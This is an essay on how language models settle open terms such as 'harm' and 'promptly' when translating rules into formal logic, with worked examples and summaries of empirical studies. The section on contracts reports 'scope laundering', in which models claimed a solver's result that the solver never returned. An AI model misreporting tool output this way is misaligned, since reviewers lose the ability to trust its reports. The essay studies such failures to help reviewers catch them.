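# How language models settle vague terms when they turn rules into formal logic

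## What makes a rule term open, and why a formal rule must deal with it

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something. Statutes, contracts, terms of service, hospital protocols and company policies all contain norms. A formalization of a norm is a version of it in logic or computer code, or the act of writing that version. Given the facts of a case, a machine can use the formal version to derive a verdict, such as "breach" or "no breach". Programmers and lawyers have long written formalizations by hand, for uses such as tax calculations and benefit claims. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can now write the first draft for a person to approve.

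Words such as "reasonable", "harm" and "promptly" are open because people apply them easily in most cases but disagree about the others. A program that must return a verdict needs a definite condition for the disputed cases too. A language model that writes the program will often supply one, and the code may not show that other conditions were possible. Whoever approves the code then also approves an interpretation of the rule, perhaps without noticing.

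### A norm in logical notation

An invented norm, of the kind found in data-protection policies, will serve as the running example:

> A provider must promptly notify users of any incident that causes them harm, and take reasonable steps to limit it.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds two operators to ordinary logic. O(a) means that a is obligatory, and P(a) means that a is permitted. Each operator can define the other: P(a) is the same as ¬O(¬a), where ¬ means "not", so an act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. A prohibition is O(¬a), an obligation not to do a. For a single provider, the example becomes two formulas:

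(1) ∀i ∀u [ Harm(i,u) → O( PromptNotice(i,u) ) ]

(2) ∀i ∀u [ Harm(i,u) → O( ReasonableSteps(i,u) ) ]

The letter i stands for an incident and u for a user. The sign ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "if … then". Harm(i,u) is a predicate, a symbol that is true or false of the things in its brackets. It is true when incident i harms user u. PromptNotice(i,u) is true when the provider promptly notifies u of i, and ReasonableSteps(i,u) is true when the provider takes reasonable steps to limit the harm i does to u. Formula (1) therefore means that, for every incident and every user, if the incident harms the user, the provider has an obligation to notify that user promptly. The provider is in breach of (1) when Harm(i,u) is true and PromptNotice(i,u) is false.

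Formula (1) does not yet settle what counts as harm or how fast is prompt. The English words have merely moved inside the names of predicates, where they are as unclear as before. The commitment comes when someone defines the predicates so that a machine can compute them:

Harm(i,u) ↔ Physical(i,u) ∨ Financial(i,u)

PromptNotice(i,u) ↔ noticeTime(i,u) − discoveryTime(i) ≤ 72 hours

Here ↔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". These two lines contain three decisions that are not in the English sentence: emotional harm does not count, the limit is 72 hours, and that period starts when the provider discovers the incident, not when the incident begins. Each is an interpretive assumption, a proposition about what the norm means that the formalization needs and the text does not state. Even formula (2) depends on one, since the "it" in "limit it" could refer to the incident instead of the harm.

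### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Bank" may mean the side of a river or a financial institution. One test for ambiguity is to list the candidate meanings and look for a case that falls clearly under one and clearly outside another. A muddy riverside is such a case for "bank". If two people disagree about whether it is a bank, they have to agree on which meaning they are using, because examining the riverside more closely will not help them. Whole sentences, such as "limit it", can also be ambiguous.

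A word is vague if, even within a single meaning, it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. We can test for vagueness by holding the meaning fixed, supplying all the facts and changing the case in small steps. For example, a notice sent within an hour of discovery is prompt and one sent after three months is not, but promptness doesn't end at any particular minute in between. Someone who knows exactly when the notice was sent may still not know whether it was prompt.

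Ambiguity and vagueness often occur together, and choosing which meanings a term covers removes only the ambiguity. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, a study of how language models settle contested words, give the example of "harmful". It may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and once a reader has picked emotional harm, it often remains unclear whether a given case amounts to it. "Harm" in the running example could likewise cover physical, financial or emotional harm, and even if all three count, each has doubtful cases. A user who finds that strangers have read her messages may be irritated for ten minutes, sleep badly for a week or develop lasting anxiety, and it is unclear where in that range emotional harm begins. It is also unclear whether a loss of two cents or an unpaid afternoon spent replacing a bank card is financial harm, or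 whether a headache is physical harm.

Anyone who formalizes a rule about "harm" has to write down which kinds of harm count. This is true whether the word has several meanings or a single general one, a setback to someone's interests, that covers physical, financial and emotional harm. Which description is right is a real question for linguists, but it makes little difference to the person writing the formal rule.

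Open texture is the possibility that an unforeseen case will leave the application of even a well-defined word unsettled. It is harder to see because it can affect a word that gives no trouble today. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, in an attack on a crude form of verificationism, the doctrine that ties the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) reproduces his examples. In one, a man says that there is a cat next door, goes to look, and finds a cat. If the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, it is unclear whether it is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. In another, a chemist defines gold by its spectrum, with what seems absolute precision, and then finds a substance that passes every test for gold but also emits a new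 sort of radiation. In both cases, the earlier use of the word does not determine whether it still applies.

Waismann distinguished vagueness, which more accurate rules can remedy, from open texture, which they cannot, because the author of a rule does not know where the next doubt will come from. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for example, that people could make "tall" less vague by agreeing to call a man tall when he measures at least 1.835 metres. One can test a term for open texture by writing the sharpest definition available and then looking for the assumptions behind it. In an example that Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, people who used the word "mother" long assumed that the woman who produces the ovum also carries the foetus. Once medicine could separate the two roles, the meaning of the word did not settle which woman was the mother.

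The 72-hour limit shows the same thing on a smaller scale. It has no borderline durations, since 71 hours is in time and 73 is late. But it presupposes that an organisation discovers an incident at one moment. Suppose that monitoring software flags the incident on Monday, a contractor sees the flag on Wednesday and dismisses it, and the security team understands on Friday what has happened. Nobody can say when the 72 hours ran out. The drafter should define "discovery", but the words in the definition will have presuppositions of their own. Open texture can also turn into ambiguity. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers who meet an unexpected case may simply decide it, may coin new terms ("gestational mother"), or may let the old word acquire a second sense, which makes it ambiguous.

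Philosophers dispute how separate vagueness and open texture are. The article *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether one is a kind of the other. They also report a widely held view that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", do not have open texture because science will eventually find the boundary. That exception would be of little use to a drafter, because "incident", "user" and "notice" do not name natural kinds.

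An open term is a term in a norm that is ambiguous, vague or open-textured in a way that can change a verdict. "Users", for example, may have borderline cases, but they don't change the verdict on a particular incident if everyone affected has a paid account and logs in daily. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" as their umbrella term.

### Why deduction cannot finish the job

The best-known discussion of such words in law is in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), which imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart, a British legal philosopher, held that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use it to communicate a rule. Around this core, he argued, lies a penumbra of debatable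 cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers a debatable case such as a toy automobile, because the object itself does not settle the question.

Hart concluded that because applying a rule in the penumbra requires a decision, the verdict there cannot be deduced from the rule alone. The decision may be rational and well argued, but the argument will not be logically conclusive. A machine that executes a formal rule does nothing except deduce, so it can reach a verdict about the toy automobile only if somebody has already added the missing decision as a premise or supplies it when the case comes up. If a formalization returns a verdict for every case, its author has decided the penumbral cases beforehand.

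In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that human rule-makers cannot settle every case beforehand because they have two handicaps. They do not know all the combinations of fact that the future will bring, and because of that their aims are partly indeterminate. Those who banned vehicles had chosen peace and quiet over cars and buses, but they had not weighed it against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because they had not thought of that case. When it arises, they have to weigh the two interests for the first time, and in doing so they make their original aim more definite.

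Hart also described what happens when lawyers refuse to leave room for this. They pick out certain features of the plain case and insist that these are necessary and sufficient for the rule to apply, whatever else may be true of a new case. This makes the rule more predictable, though it settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A definition with the sign ↔ ("exactly when") has this form, because it states necessary and sufficient conditions. The definition of Harm above would exclude every emotional injury from an incident, including kinds that its author could not have pictured. Hart thought that every legal system compromises between certainty and later, better-informed choice, so he did not reject fixed meanings altogether. The section "Deciding which terms to settle, who settles them and when" covers where the compromise should fall.

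Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, challenged the core itself in his reply to Hart. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Fuller found a real problem but misdescribed it. Schauer argues that the example works only because the truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought that the rule prohibited it. The words therefore have meaning apart from the particular occasion, and Fuller's example shows a conflict between that meaning and a sensible result. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's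 examples, in which a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train and so breaks a rule against sleeping in the station. The passenger was asleep under any theory of what "sleep" means.

Schauer's diagnosis seems right, and it is useful to anyone reviewing a formal rule. Suppose that an intruder controls a user's mailbox and is stealing her money, and that an immediate notice to that mailbox would alert him and make him move faster. Every word of the running example clearly applies, but notifying her there would still be foolish. Sharper definitions of "harm" and "promptly" would not solve this problem, because the rule needs an exception. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) rejects Hart's view that legal rules are necessarily defeasible, that is, always subject to exceptions that nobody has listed in advance. A formalization has to deal with open terms whether Hart or Schauer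 is right.

### One late notice, six verdicts

Suppose a provider discovers an incident and notifies the affected user 54 hours later. She has lost no money and suffered no physical injury, but she has suffered emotional harm that everyone agrees is serious. Did the provider break the norm in formula (1)?

"Promptly" has at least three readings: within 24 hours, within 72 hours, and as soon as practicable. "Harm" has at least two, one that includes emotional harm and one that excludes it. The six combinations below all assume that time is counted from discovery.

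| Reading of "promptly" | Emotional harm excluded | Emotional harm included |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | No breach | Breach |
| Within 72 hours | No breach | No breach |
| As soon as practicable | No breach | Undecided |

If emotional harm does not count, Harm(i,u) is false, so the obligation never arises and the speed of the notice is irrelevant. This explains three of the four verdicts of no breach. In the fourth, emotional harm counts and the limit is 72 hours, so the provider had a duty and met it. If the provider had never sent a notice, it would by now be in breach under this fourth reading, but still not under the other three.

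Arithmetic alone cannot settle the undecided cell, because whether 54 hours was "as soon as practicable" depends on facts the case does not include, such as whether the provider had the user's address ready on the first morning or needed two days to work out who was affected. Even with those facts, the answer could be unclear, because "practicable" has borderline cases. A program forced to answer yes or no would have to invent a basis for its answer.

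The table shows that the verdict depends on choices the English sentence does not make. It should not be read as a vote, or as odds of four to one in the provider's favour, because the six combinations are not equally plausible and adding a seventh reading would change the count without changing the norm. The list of assumptions is also incomplete. If the incident began 30 hours before anyone discovered it and the clock runs from its start, the notice came after 84 hours, and the 72-hour reading with emotional harm included now yields a breach. A program can compute the verdicts under all the readings and report where they differ, as "Writing a formal rule that keeps a term open" explains.

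### Error, choice and deliberate openness

The "≤ 72 hours" in a draft is usually not a mistake, though a reviewer may want to call it one. Whether it is a mistake affects what should happen next.

A translation error is a formalization that no competent reader of the norm could defend. Writing P in place of O in formula (1) would turn the duty to notify into a permission, so no provider could be in breach. Writing ≥ in place of ≤ would count only late notices as prompt. Picking the wrong dictionary sense is also a translation error. A "provider" can be the breadwinner of a family, but nobody reading the running example in context would take it that way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set aside such cases, in which a word has several senses and one is clearly correct, as a separate and much older problem. In Hart's terms, a formalization on which automobiles are not vehicles contradicts the core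 meaning of "vehicle". A reviewer can correct a translation error without anyone's permission.

A defensible choice is different because a competent reader could have chosen otherwise. Both 24 hours and 72 hours are sensible readings of "promptly", and nothing in the text makes either wrong. Similarly, one park-keeper might count bicycles as vehicles and another might not. A reviewer who changes 72 to 24 may believe he has fixed a bug, but he has replaced one interpretation with another. The person to consult is the rule owner, meaning whoever is entitled to say what the rule is meant to require.

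Some terms are open because their drafters intended them to be. Hart's examples in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* include a statute that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leaves a specialised body to work out, perhaps after an inquiry, what that means for each trade. Another is the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, which leaves each person to balance the danger against the burden of precautions, though a court may later decide that he did so badly. "Reasonable steps" in the running example looks like such a term. Suppose a model defines ReasonableSteps(i,u) as resetting the user's password and offering her a year of credit monitoring. Both steps are sensible after many incidents, but they would be nearly useless after the publication of her private photographs, and a provider that took them would still comply with the formal rule. The main fault is using a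 fixed list at all, since the drafter had left the judgment to somebody who would know the facts. Even so, a formalization can get a deliberately open term plainly wrong, because, as Hart pointed out, even the most general standards have indisputable examples at the extremes. For instance, a provider that knows how to stop a continuing leak at no cost, and does nothing, has not taken reasonable steps.

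"Promptly" is the awkward term because the word doesn't show whether its author left out a number on purpose. The author may have wanted to allow more time for a small provider with a complicated incident, or may have had 72 hours in mind and not bothered to write it down. Only the rule owner can tell the reviewer which.

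## How a model settles a term without saying so

A reviewer can ask the rule owner about "promptly" only after noticing that the draft has already given the word a meaning, and often nothing in the draft points this out. In a silent resolution, the model formalizes one reading of a term without telling the user that there was a choice. If the model adds a note that the policy sets no deadline and that 72 hours is its own suggestion, the resolution is no longer silent, and the user can accept or change the number.

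### Five forms in one draft

Suppose a model receives the running example, with a request to put it into logic, and returns five lines:

(3) ∀i ∀u [ Harm(i,u) → O( PromptNotice(i,u) ) ]

(4) ∀i ∀u [ Harm(i,u) → O( Steps(i,u) ) ]

(5) Harm(i,u) ↔ Physical(i,u) ∨ Financial(i,u)

(6) PromptNotice(i,u) ↔ noticeTime(i,u) − discoveryTime(i) ≤ 72 hours

(7) Steps(i,u) ↔ PasswordReset(i,u) ∧ CreditMonitoring(i,u)

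A machine could run this draft once someone supplied the facts of a case. The draft settles vague terms without saying so in five different ways, which need different checks.

The invented number in line (6) is the easiest to catch. A reviewer can list every number, unit and date in the formal text and look for each one in the norm, which does not contain "72". The start and end of the period also need checking. The end, noticeTime, could be when the provider sent the message or when the user received it.

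Line (5) is narrower than the word it defines, since it leaves out emotional harm. A definition can also be too wide. If the model had written Harm(i,u) ↔ DataExposed(i,u), the provider would have to notify a user after someone copied her encrypted files but could not read them. A reader can check for both errors by looking for a case that only the word covers, and then for one that only the definition covers.

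A dropped qualifier is harder to see because nothing in the formal text marks the gap. Lines (4) and (7) contain nothing that represents "reasonable" or "to limit it". To find such an omission, the reviewer has to go through the English and check that each adjective, adverb and condition has a matching symbol.

The ∧ in line (7) requires the provider to take both steps, whereas ∨ would require only one. Suppose the leak exposed the fitness records of a fifteen-year-old who has no credit history to monitor, and the provider only reset her password. The provider is in breach under ∧ but has complied under ∨. The policy supports neither sign, because the model supplied the list of steps itself. Even when the norm contains a connective, its meaning may be unclear. For example, the "and" in "staff and visitors must show a pass" does not limit the rule to people who are both. For each ∧ and ∨,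 the reviewer can construct a case in which only one side is true and check whether the verdict fits the norm. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had eight models formalize complaint-handling rules from an Australian telecommunications code, and reported that models sometimes joined conditions with "and" where the text called for "or". Those were translation errors, because the text made clear which connective was correct.

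Physical(i,u) and Financial(i,u) have no definition. Each is an open predicate, a yes-or-no symbol whose truth someone must supply for each case. Line (5) does not help anyone decide whether a loss of two cents is financial harm, though it seems to explain harm. In use, a clerk may tick a box, or another model may fill in the field. If neither happens, many programs treat the missing value as false, and then the duty to notify never arises. Open predicates are often the right choice, as "Writing a formal rule that keeps a term open" explains, but only if people know that they are there. The reviewer should find out who will supply each value, on what instructions, and what the program does without it. In the Australian code, a supplier may close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. Horner and colleagues found that the models created suitable predicates for this compliance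 but never used them when formalizing the other clauses, so the condition could never come true and that part of the rule had no effect.

### Wrong translations that passed review

In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wiles describes accepting three wrong translations from GPT-4 and discovering the mistakes only later, while preparing the paper. He had asked the 11 January 2024 version of the model to turn four English statements into code for a logic that represents a norm as a pair of conditions and conclusions. He ran the code, told the model when he thought an output was wrong, and eventually accepted all four translations.

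Two of the three were plain errors that no reading of "tie" or "manager" could justify. One statement required anyone without a tie, and anyone blond, to leave the room. The code meant to check this returned "true" for everybody, including a woman who wore a tie and was not blond. Another statement required a secretary to write down whatever action a manager was obliged to perform. The code never checked who was a manager, so it gave a secretary a duty because of Dave, who was not a manager. The model had written a comment beside that test giving the opposite result as the expected one.

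In the remaining case, the text did leave an expression undefined. A satellite had to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, and the model measured the distance with a library function, GeoDistance. That function measures along the surface of the Earth and ignores altitude, so it returns zero if one craft is 400 kilometres directly above another. The phrase "kilometres from" does not specify a method of measurement, so the model had to choose one, and the only record of its choice was the function's name. Wiles thinks the rule plainly means the distance between the two spacecraft. He seems right, in which case the model chose the wrong method. Reviewers who look up the definitions of predicates should look up library functions too.

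Even the translation that worked contained a hidden decision. For a rule that every man must run, GPT-4 wrote code that declared its subject to be a man instead of checking whether the subject was one. If the law later changed who counts as a man, someone would have to edit every rule that mentions the category. The code about ties did not mention time, so it did not settle whether a person who took off his tie an hour ago must leave. Wiles found that the translations never included time unless he demanded it.

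The three failures in four attempts don't establish an error rate for language models, because Wiles used one model, now old, in one session without repeated trials, and judged the results himself. The study still shows that code that runs and reads well can get past a motivated reviewer, and that reviewers need test cases where a wrong rule would give a different answer from the right one.

### Recognising an ambiguity and answering anyway

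A model may settle a term without saying so because it missed the alternatives, but that cannot fully explain it. When Wiles gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, the model produced ways around it, including one that depended on whether "harm" is physical or psychological.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the gap between recognising an ambiguity and acting on it. They took 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels a question as ambiguous if its answer depends on what the asker meant, and 575 of them were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models did two separate tasks with the questions. In the first, they responded to each question, and in the second, they judged whether it was ambiguous, using a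 definition in the prompt. Another model, GPT-5 nano, labelled the responses from the first task by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

When asked about ambiguity, eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie report that when the task was to answer, 80 to 95% of responses gave only an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The table gives the results for six of the models, tested without supporting documents.

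| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
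| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The results on clear questions weaken the claim that models can detect ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B called clear and ambiguous questions ambiguous almost equally often, so its answers did very little to distinguish them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each called ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. A reviewer who asks such a model whether a rule is ambiguous can expect many false alarms.

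The figure of 80 to 95% also has two problems. A response that gives one answer for the 1982 film and another for the 1999 version would count as "only answered", even though it makes the ambiguity clear. The labels are also not fully consistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, 99.5% of responses contained an answer, none contained a refusal and 0.3% contained a clarifying question. By definition, at least 99% should therefore have been "only answered", but GPT-5 nano put only 91.7% in that category. Neither problem changes the finding that the models hardly ever asked for clarification.

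How far the finding applies to norms is less certain. All ten models are old, and newer ones may ask more often. A date or a name would clear up the question about Annie, but no single fact settles what "reasonable" means. Su and Cardie also sorted the ambiguities by type, and found that models rarely pointed to scope, meaning the level of detail the asker wants, although people often did. Their example is a question about where fighting happened in the First World War, which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. Doubts about "harm" seem closer to this kind of ambiguity than to confusion between two people with the same name, so the models could well recognize ambiguity less often in rules.

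### Unstated assumptions in contracts

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) starts from ContractNLI, a dataset that draws on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract with a statement and is labeled by whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

Wang and colleagues replaced the original labels with stricter ones. Under their definitions, a passage P entails a statement H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, meaning no possible situation makes P true and H false. P contradicts H if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, and every other pair is neutral. When they applied these definitions to 400 examples, 71 labels moved from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral". Only 14 moved from "neutral" to "entailed".

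One passage allows a recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The passage doesn't guarantee that the agreement states this purpose. A lawyer might well assume that it does, and infer that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose not stated in the agreement. People make this ordinary interpretive assumption without noticing, but a formalization has to include it to reach the same conclusion.

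The annotators found it hard to tell "entailed" from "neutral". Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627 (which corrects for chance agreement). Most disagreements were between those two labels, and a logician decided them. At least one published label looks too strict. Under that label, a clause covering information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed" does not entail that spoken information may count, though speech is surely a way of disclosing information.

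Five models then labelled the examples with the annotation guideline as their prompt. Under the guideline, labels must rest on the passage alone, without assuming legal knowledge or common business practice. In a separate condition, each model translated the passage and the statement into logic, and Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, computed the label. The error columns in the table show shares of all examples.

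| Model | "Neutral" labelled "entailed": model alone | With solver | "Entailed" labelled "neutral": model alone | With solver | Accuracy: model alone | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 63.1% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% | 68.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% | 65.1% | 48.3% |
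| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 55.9% | 42.1% |

Without the solver, models often accepted statements that the passage did not support, even though they were told to assume nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to unstated assumptions. With the solver, every model made this error less often, but failing to accept supported statements became more common because the formulas lacked necessary premises. Overall accuracy rose only for Claude. Unusable code probably explains part of the drop for other models. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs still failed, compared with none of Claude's.

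Using a solver does not stop a model from adding its own assumptions when it translates a passage into formal logic. In one example, the passage required a party to return materials on request, and the model added axioms about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the contract, none of which were in the passage. Wang and colleagues also mention invented assumptions about harm. Z3, the solver, treats these axioms the same way as those that come from the contract. But a reviewer can look for them and strike them out, because each assumption must appear as a line in the formal text before the solver can use it.

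That advantage disappears if the solver never runs. In another condition, the models were supposed to label the examples by running the solver on their formulas, but they often reported a label that the solver did not return. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding Qwen's invalid programs lowers its rate to 28.6%. A reviewer should therefore ask for the solver's own output when a model reports that a solver confirmed its reading.

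These experiments concern what follows from a contract, not whether a particular notice was prompt. Still, they are closer to formalizing rules than questions about films are, and they include a model from 2026.

### Possible causes

Su and Cardie blame the rewards that developers use in training. Models learn to produce responses that human raters find helpful, and if raters prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, training doesn't reward a model for pointing out an ambiguity it has detected. This is plausible, but Su and Cardie did not test it. Testing it would require training otherwise similar models under different rewards and comparing how often they produce clarifying questions.

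Su and Cardie tested the effect of context by running the same questions with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. None of the ten models asked more clarifying questions about ambiguous items when given the passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. These changes are small (about a dozen questions for Sonnet), but their direction is consistent. Recognition changed less predictably. GPT-4o's rate fell from 80.3% to 62.4%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 65.2% to 81.4%. Su and Cardie suspect that supporting passages make a question look answerable, whether or not they settle what it means. The experiment is better evidence for the effect on asking than for this explanation. Someone formalizing a policy usually gives the model the whole document along with definitions and sample translations, which might have a similar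 effect, but the experiment did not test this.

The required output format may also be why a model doesn't report that a term is open. The prompt that worked best for Horner and colleagues told the model to output a single XML element containing rules, and its worked examples had the same form. A model that followed these instructions exactly could not report an open term. Horner and colleagues tried different output formats, but they scored the rules for qualities such as completeness and correct syntax and did not measure whether the model reported open terms, so this explanation is untested.

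Adding a space for the model to state its assumptions would probably not be enough. Wang and colleagues told their models to write the contract's assumptions as explicit logical statements, but the models still omitted some that the inference needed and invented others. The section "Asking the rule owner a question that settles the matter" covers what happens when a model is told to ask questions.

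### People make silent choices too

Human coders do not all arrive at the same formal rule, so a model that departs from one coder's version has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can defeat another. In the first week they worked separately on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. Before coding the second week's provisions, again separately, they spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of key terms. The average similarity of their code rose from 4.27% to 57.64%.

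Horner and colleagues summarise the experiment in more detail. One of them, Guido Governatori, was also a co-author of the original study.

| What the coders agreed on | Working separately | After agreeing on key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

Counting only exact matches overstates the disagreement, because two coders can use different names for the same condition. Counting rules with the same meaning is a better measure, and by that measure experienced coders agreed on only about a quarter to a half of the rules, even with a shared vocabulary. Witt and colleagues found that vagueness and ambiguous sentence structure were among the reasons. The improvement between the weeks is less certain evidence that a shared vocabulary helps, because the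 coders worked on different provisions each time and the later ones may have been easier.

Human coders also drop conditions. In the Australian telecommunications code, a supplier must explain its internal procedures to a customer who is unhappy with the time a complaint will take, or who asks for urgent treatment. Horner and colleagues found that the expert formalization they compared the models against covered only the unhappy customer. Some models included both conditions, but the scoring method penalized them for the extra rules.

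Adding a lawyer to the team doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to build software that would tell members of the public how part of the US Bankruptcy Code applied to them. The excerpt contained both definite and indefinite provisions. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the teams with a legal expert mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice, and the participants did not notice the errors. The tools tended to make the law stricter than it is. The participants were students working on an experimental task, so a government department with more time might do better. But the tilt towards strictness matters to anyone reviewing a formal rule, because choices that each look minor can all work against the same people.

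People and models both make these choices, so the procedure around the coder matters. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) report in *Catala* that French administrative agencies have their lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language before anyone programs a statute. The specification is supposed to make the legal interpretations explicit. The programmers then work from it and often never look at the statute again, so they are unlikely to catch an interpretation that the lawyers left out. When a language model translates a statute directly into code, there is no specification at all unless someone asks for one.

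## Deciding which terms to settle, who settles them and when

Builders of legal software had to settle vague words such as "vehicle" long before language models existed. From the 1970s to the 1990s, they mostly wrote expert systems, which are programs that apply rules typed in by people. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) describes two ways for such a program to handle an open term. In settlement at application, the program has no definition and prompts someone to decide whether the term fits each case. In settlement in advance, the builder adds an interpretive rule that supplies the answer before any case arises.

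### The officer or the builder

Janeček and Sartor illustrate the difference with Hart's park. Suppose a program contains a single rule:

Rule 1: x may not enter the park if x is a vehicle.

John wants to bring in his racing bike. The program asks him whether it is a vehicle, he answers yes, and the program concludes that the bike must stay out. The builder could instead have added a second rule:

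Rule 2: x is a vehicle if x is a bicycle.

Now the program only needs to know whether John's machine is a bicycle, and he can answer that without interpreting anything.

Rule 2 moves what Janeček and Sartor call interpretive power from the officer who applies the rule to the builder of the program. In their example, a young child named Tom arrives with a children's bicycle. An officer working with Rule 1 alone could easily conclude that it is not a vehicle. Once the program includes Rule 2, she cannot easily act on that view unless the builder has also provided a way to make exceptions.

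Leaving a vague term to be settled when the rule is applied doesn't determine who settles it. In the dialogue above, John classifies his own bike, and he wants to ride it in the park. Similarly, if a provider's staff tell a program whether their notice to a user was prompt, the provider is judging its own conduct.

An early and influential program left vague terms unsettled. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a form of logic that a computer can run. Most of the act's conditions for citizenship are concrete, such as a person's date and place of birth, but at the lowest level of detail the act uses phrases like "having reasonable excuse" and "having sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that each vague condition was met and attached the condition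 to its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character," so readers could see what remained to be decided.

Sergot and colleagues dealt with official discretion in a similar way. One clause lets the Secretary of State treat a twelve-month limit as six years if he thinks fit in the special circumstances of a case. They wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to apply it, so the program specifies who decides without predicting the decision.

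Even so, the builders had to settle some questions themselves. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. The act does not say when the child becomes a citizen. Sergot and colleagues thought the wording pointed to the date of birth, but nobody knows a foundling's exact birth date, so they used the date of discovery. Their article explained this choice and noted that it would be easy to change. They also reported that they could usually tell which reading was intended where the act was imprecise or ambiguous, but this was their own judgment. One of them, a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help.

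Asking a person doesn't solve the problem if that person lacks the knowledge or the authority to answer. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon imagines a benefit for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". The program asks whether Peter's home is hard to heat, the user types "yes", and the program concludes that Peter is entitled to the benefit. This leaves all the legal difficulty to the user. The courts may already have decided what counts, for instance that any home with a resident over eighty is hard to heat, and the user's opinion cannot replace their decisions.

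In a paper from the 1980s, Bench-Capon and Sergot considered replacing a vague term with a precise one, such as the size of the heating bill, but rejected this because it imposes an interpretation that the courts may not share. They also rejected attaching probabilities or degrees of truth to the term, since nobody could sensibly determine the numbers. They proposed that the program set out the reasons for and against applying the term and leave the choice to a person. "Writing a formal rule that keeps a term open" describes logics that compare such arguments.

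### Settlement by the translator

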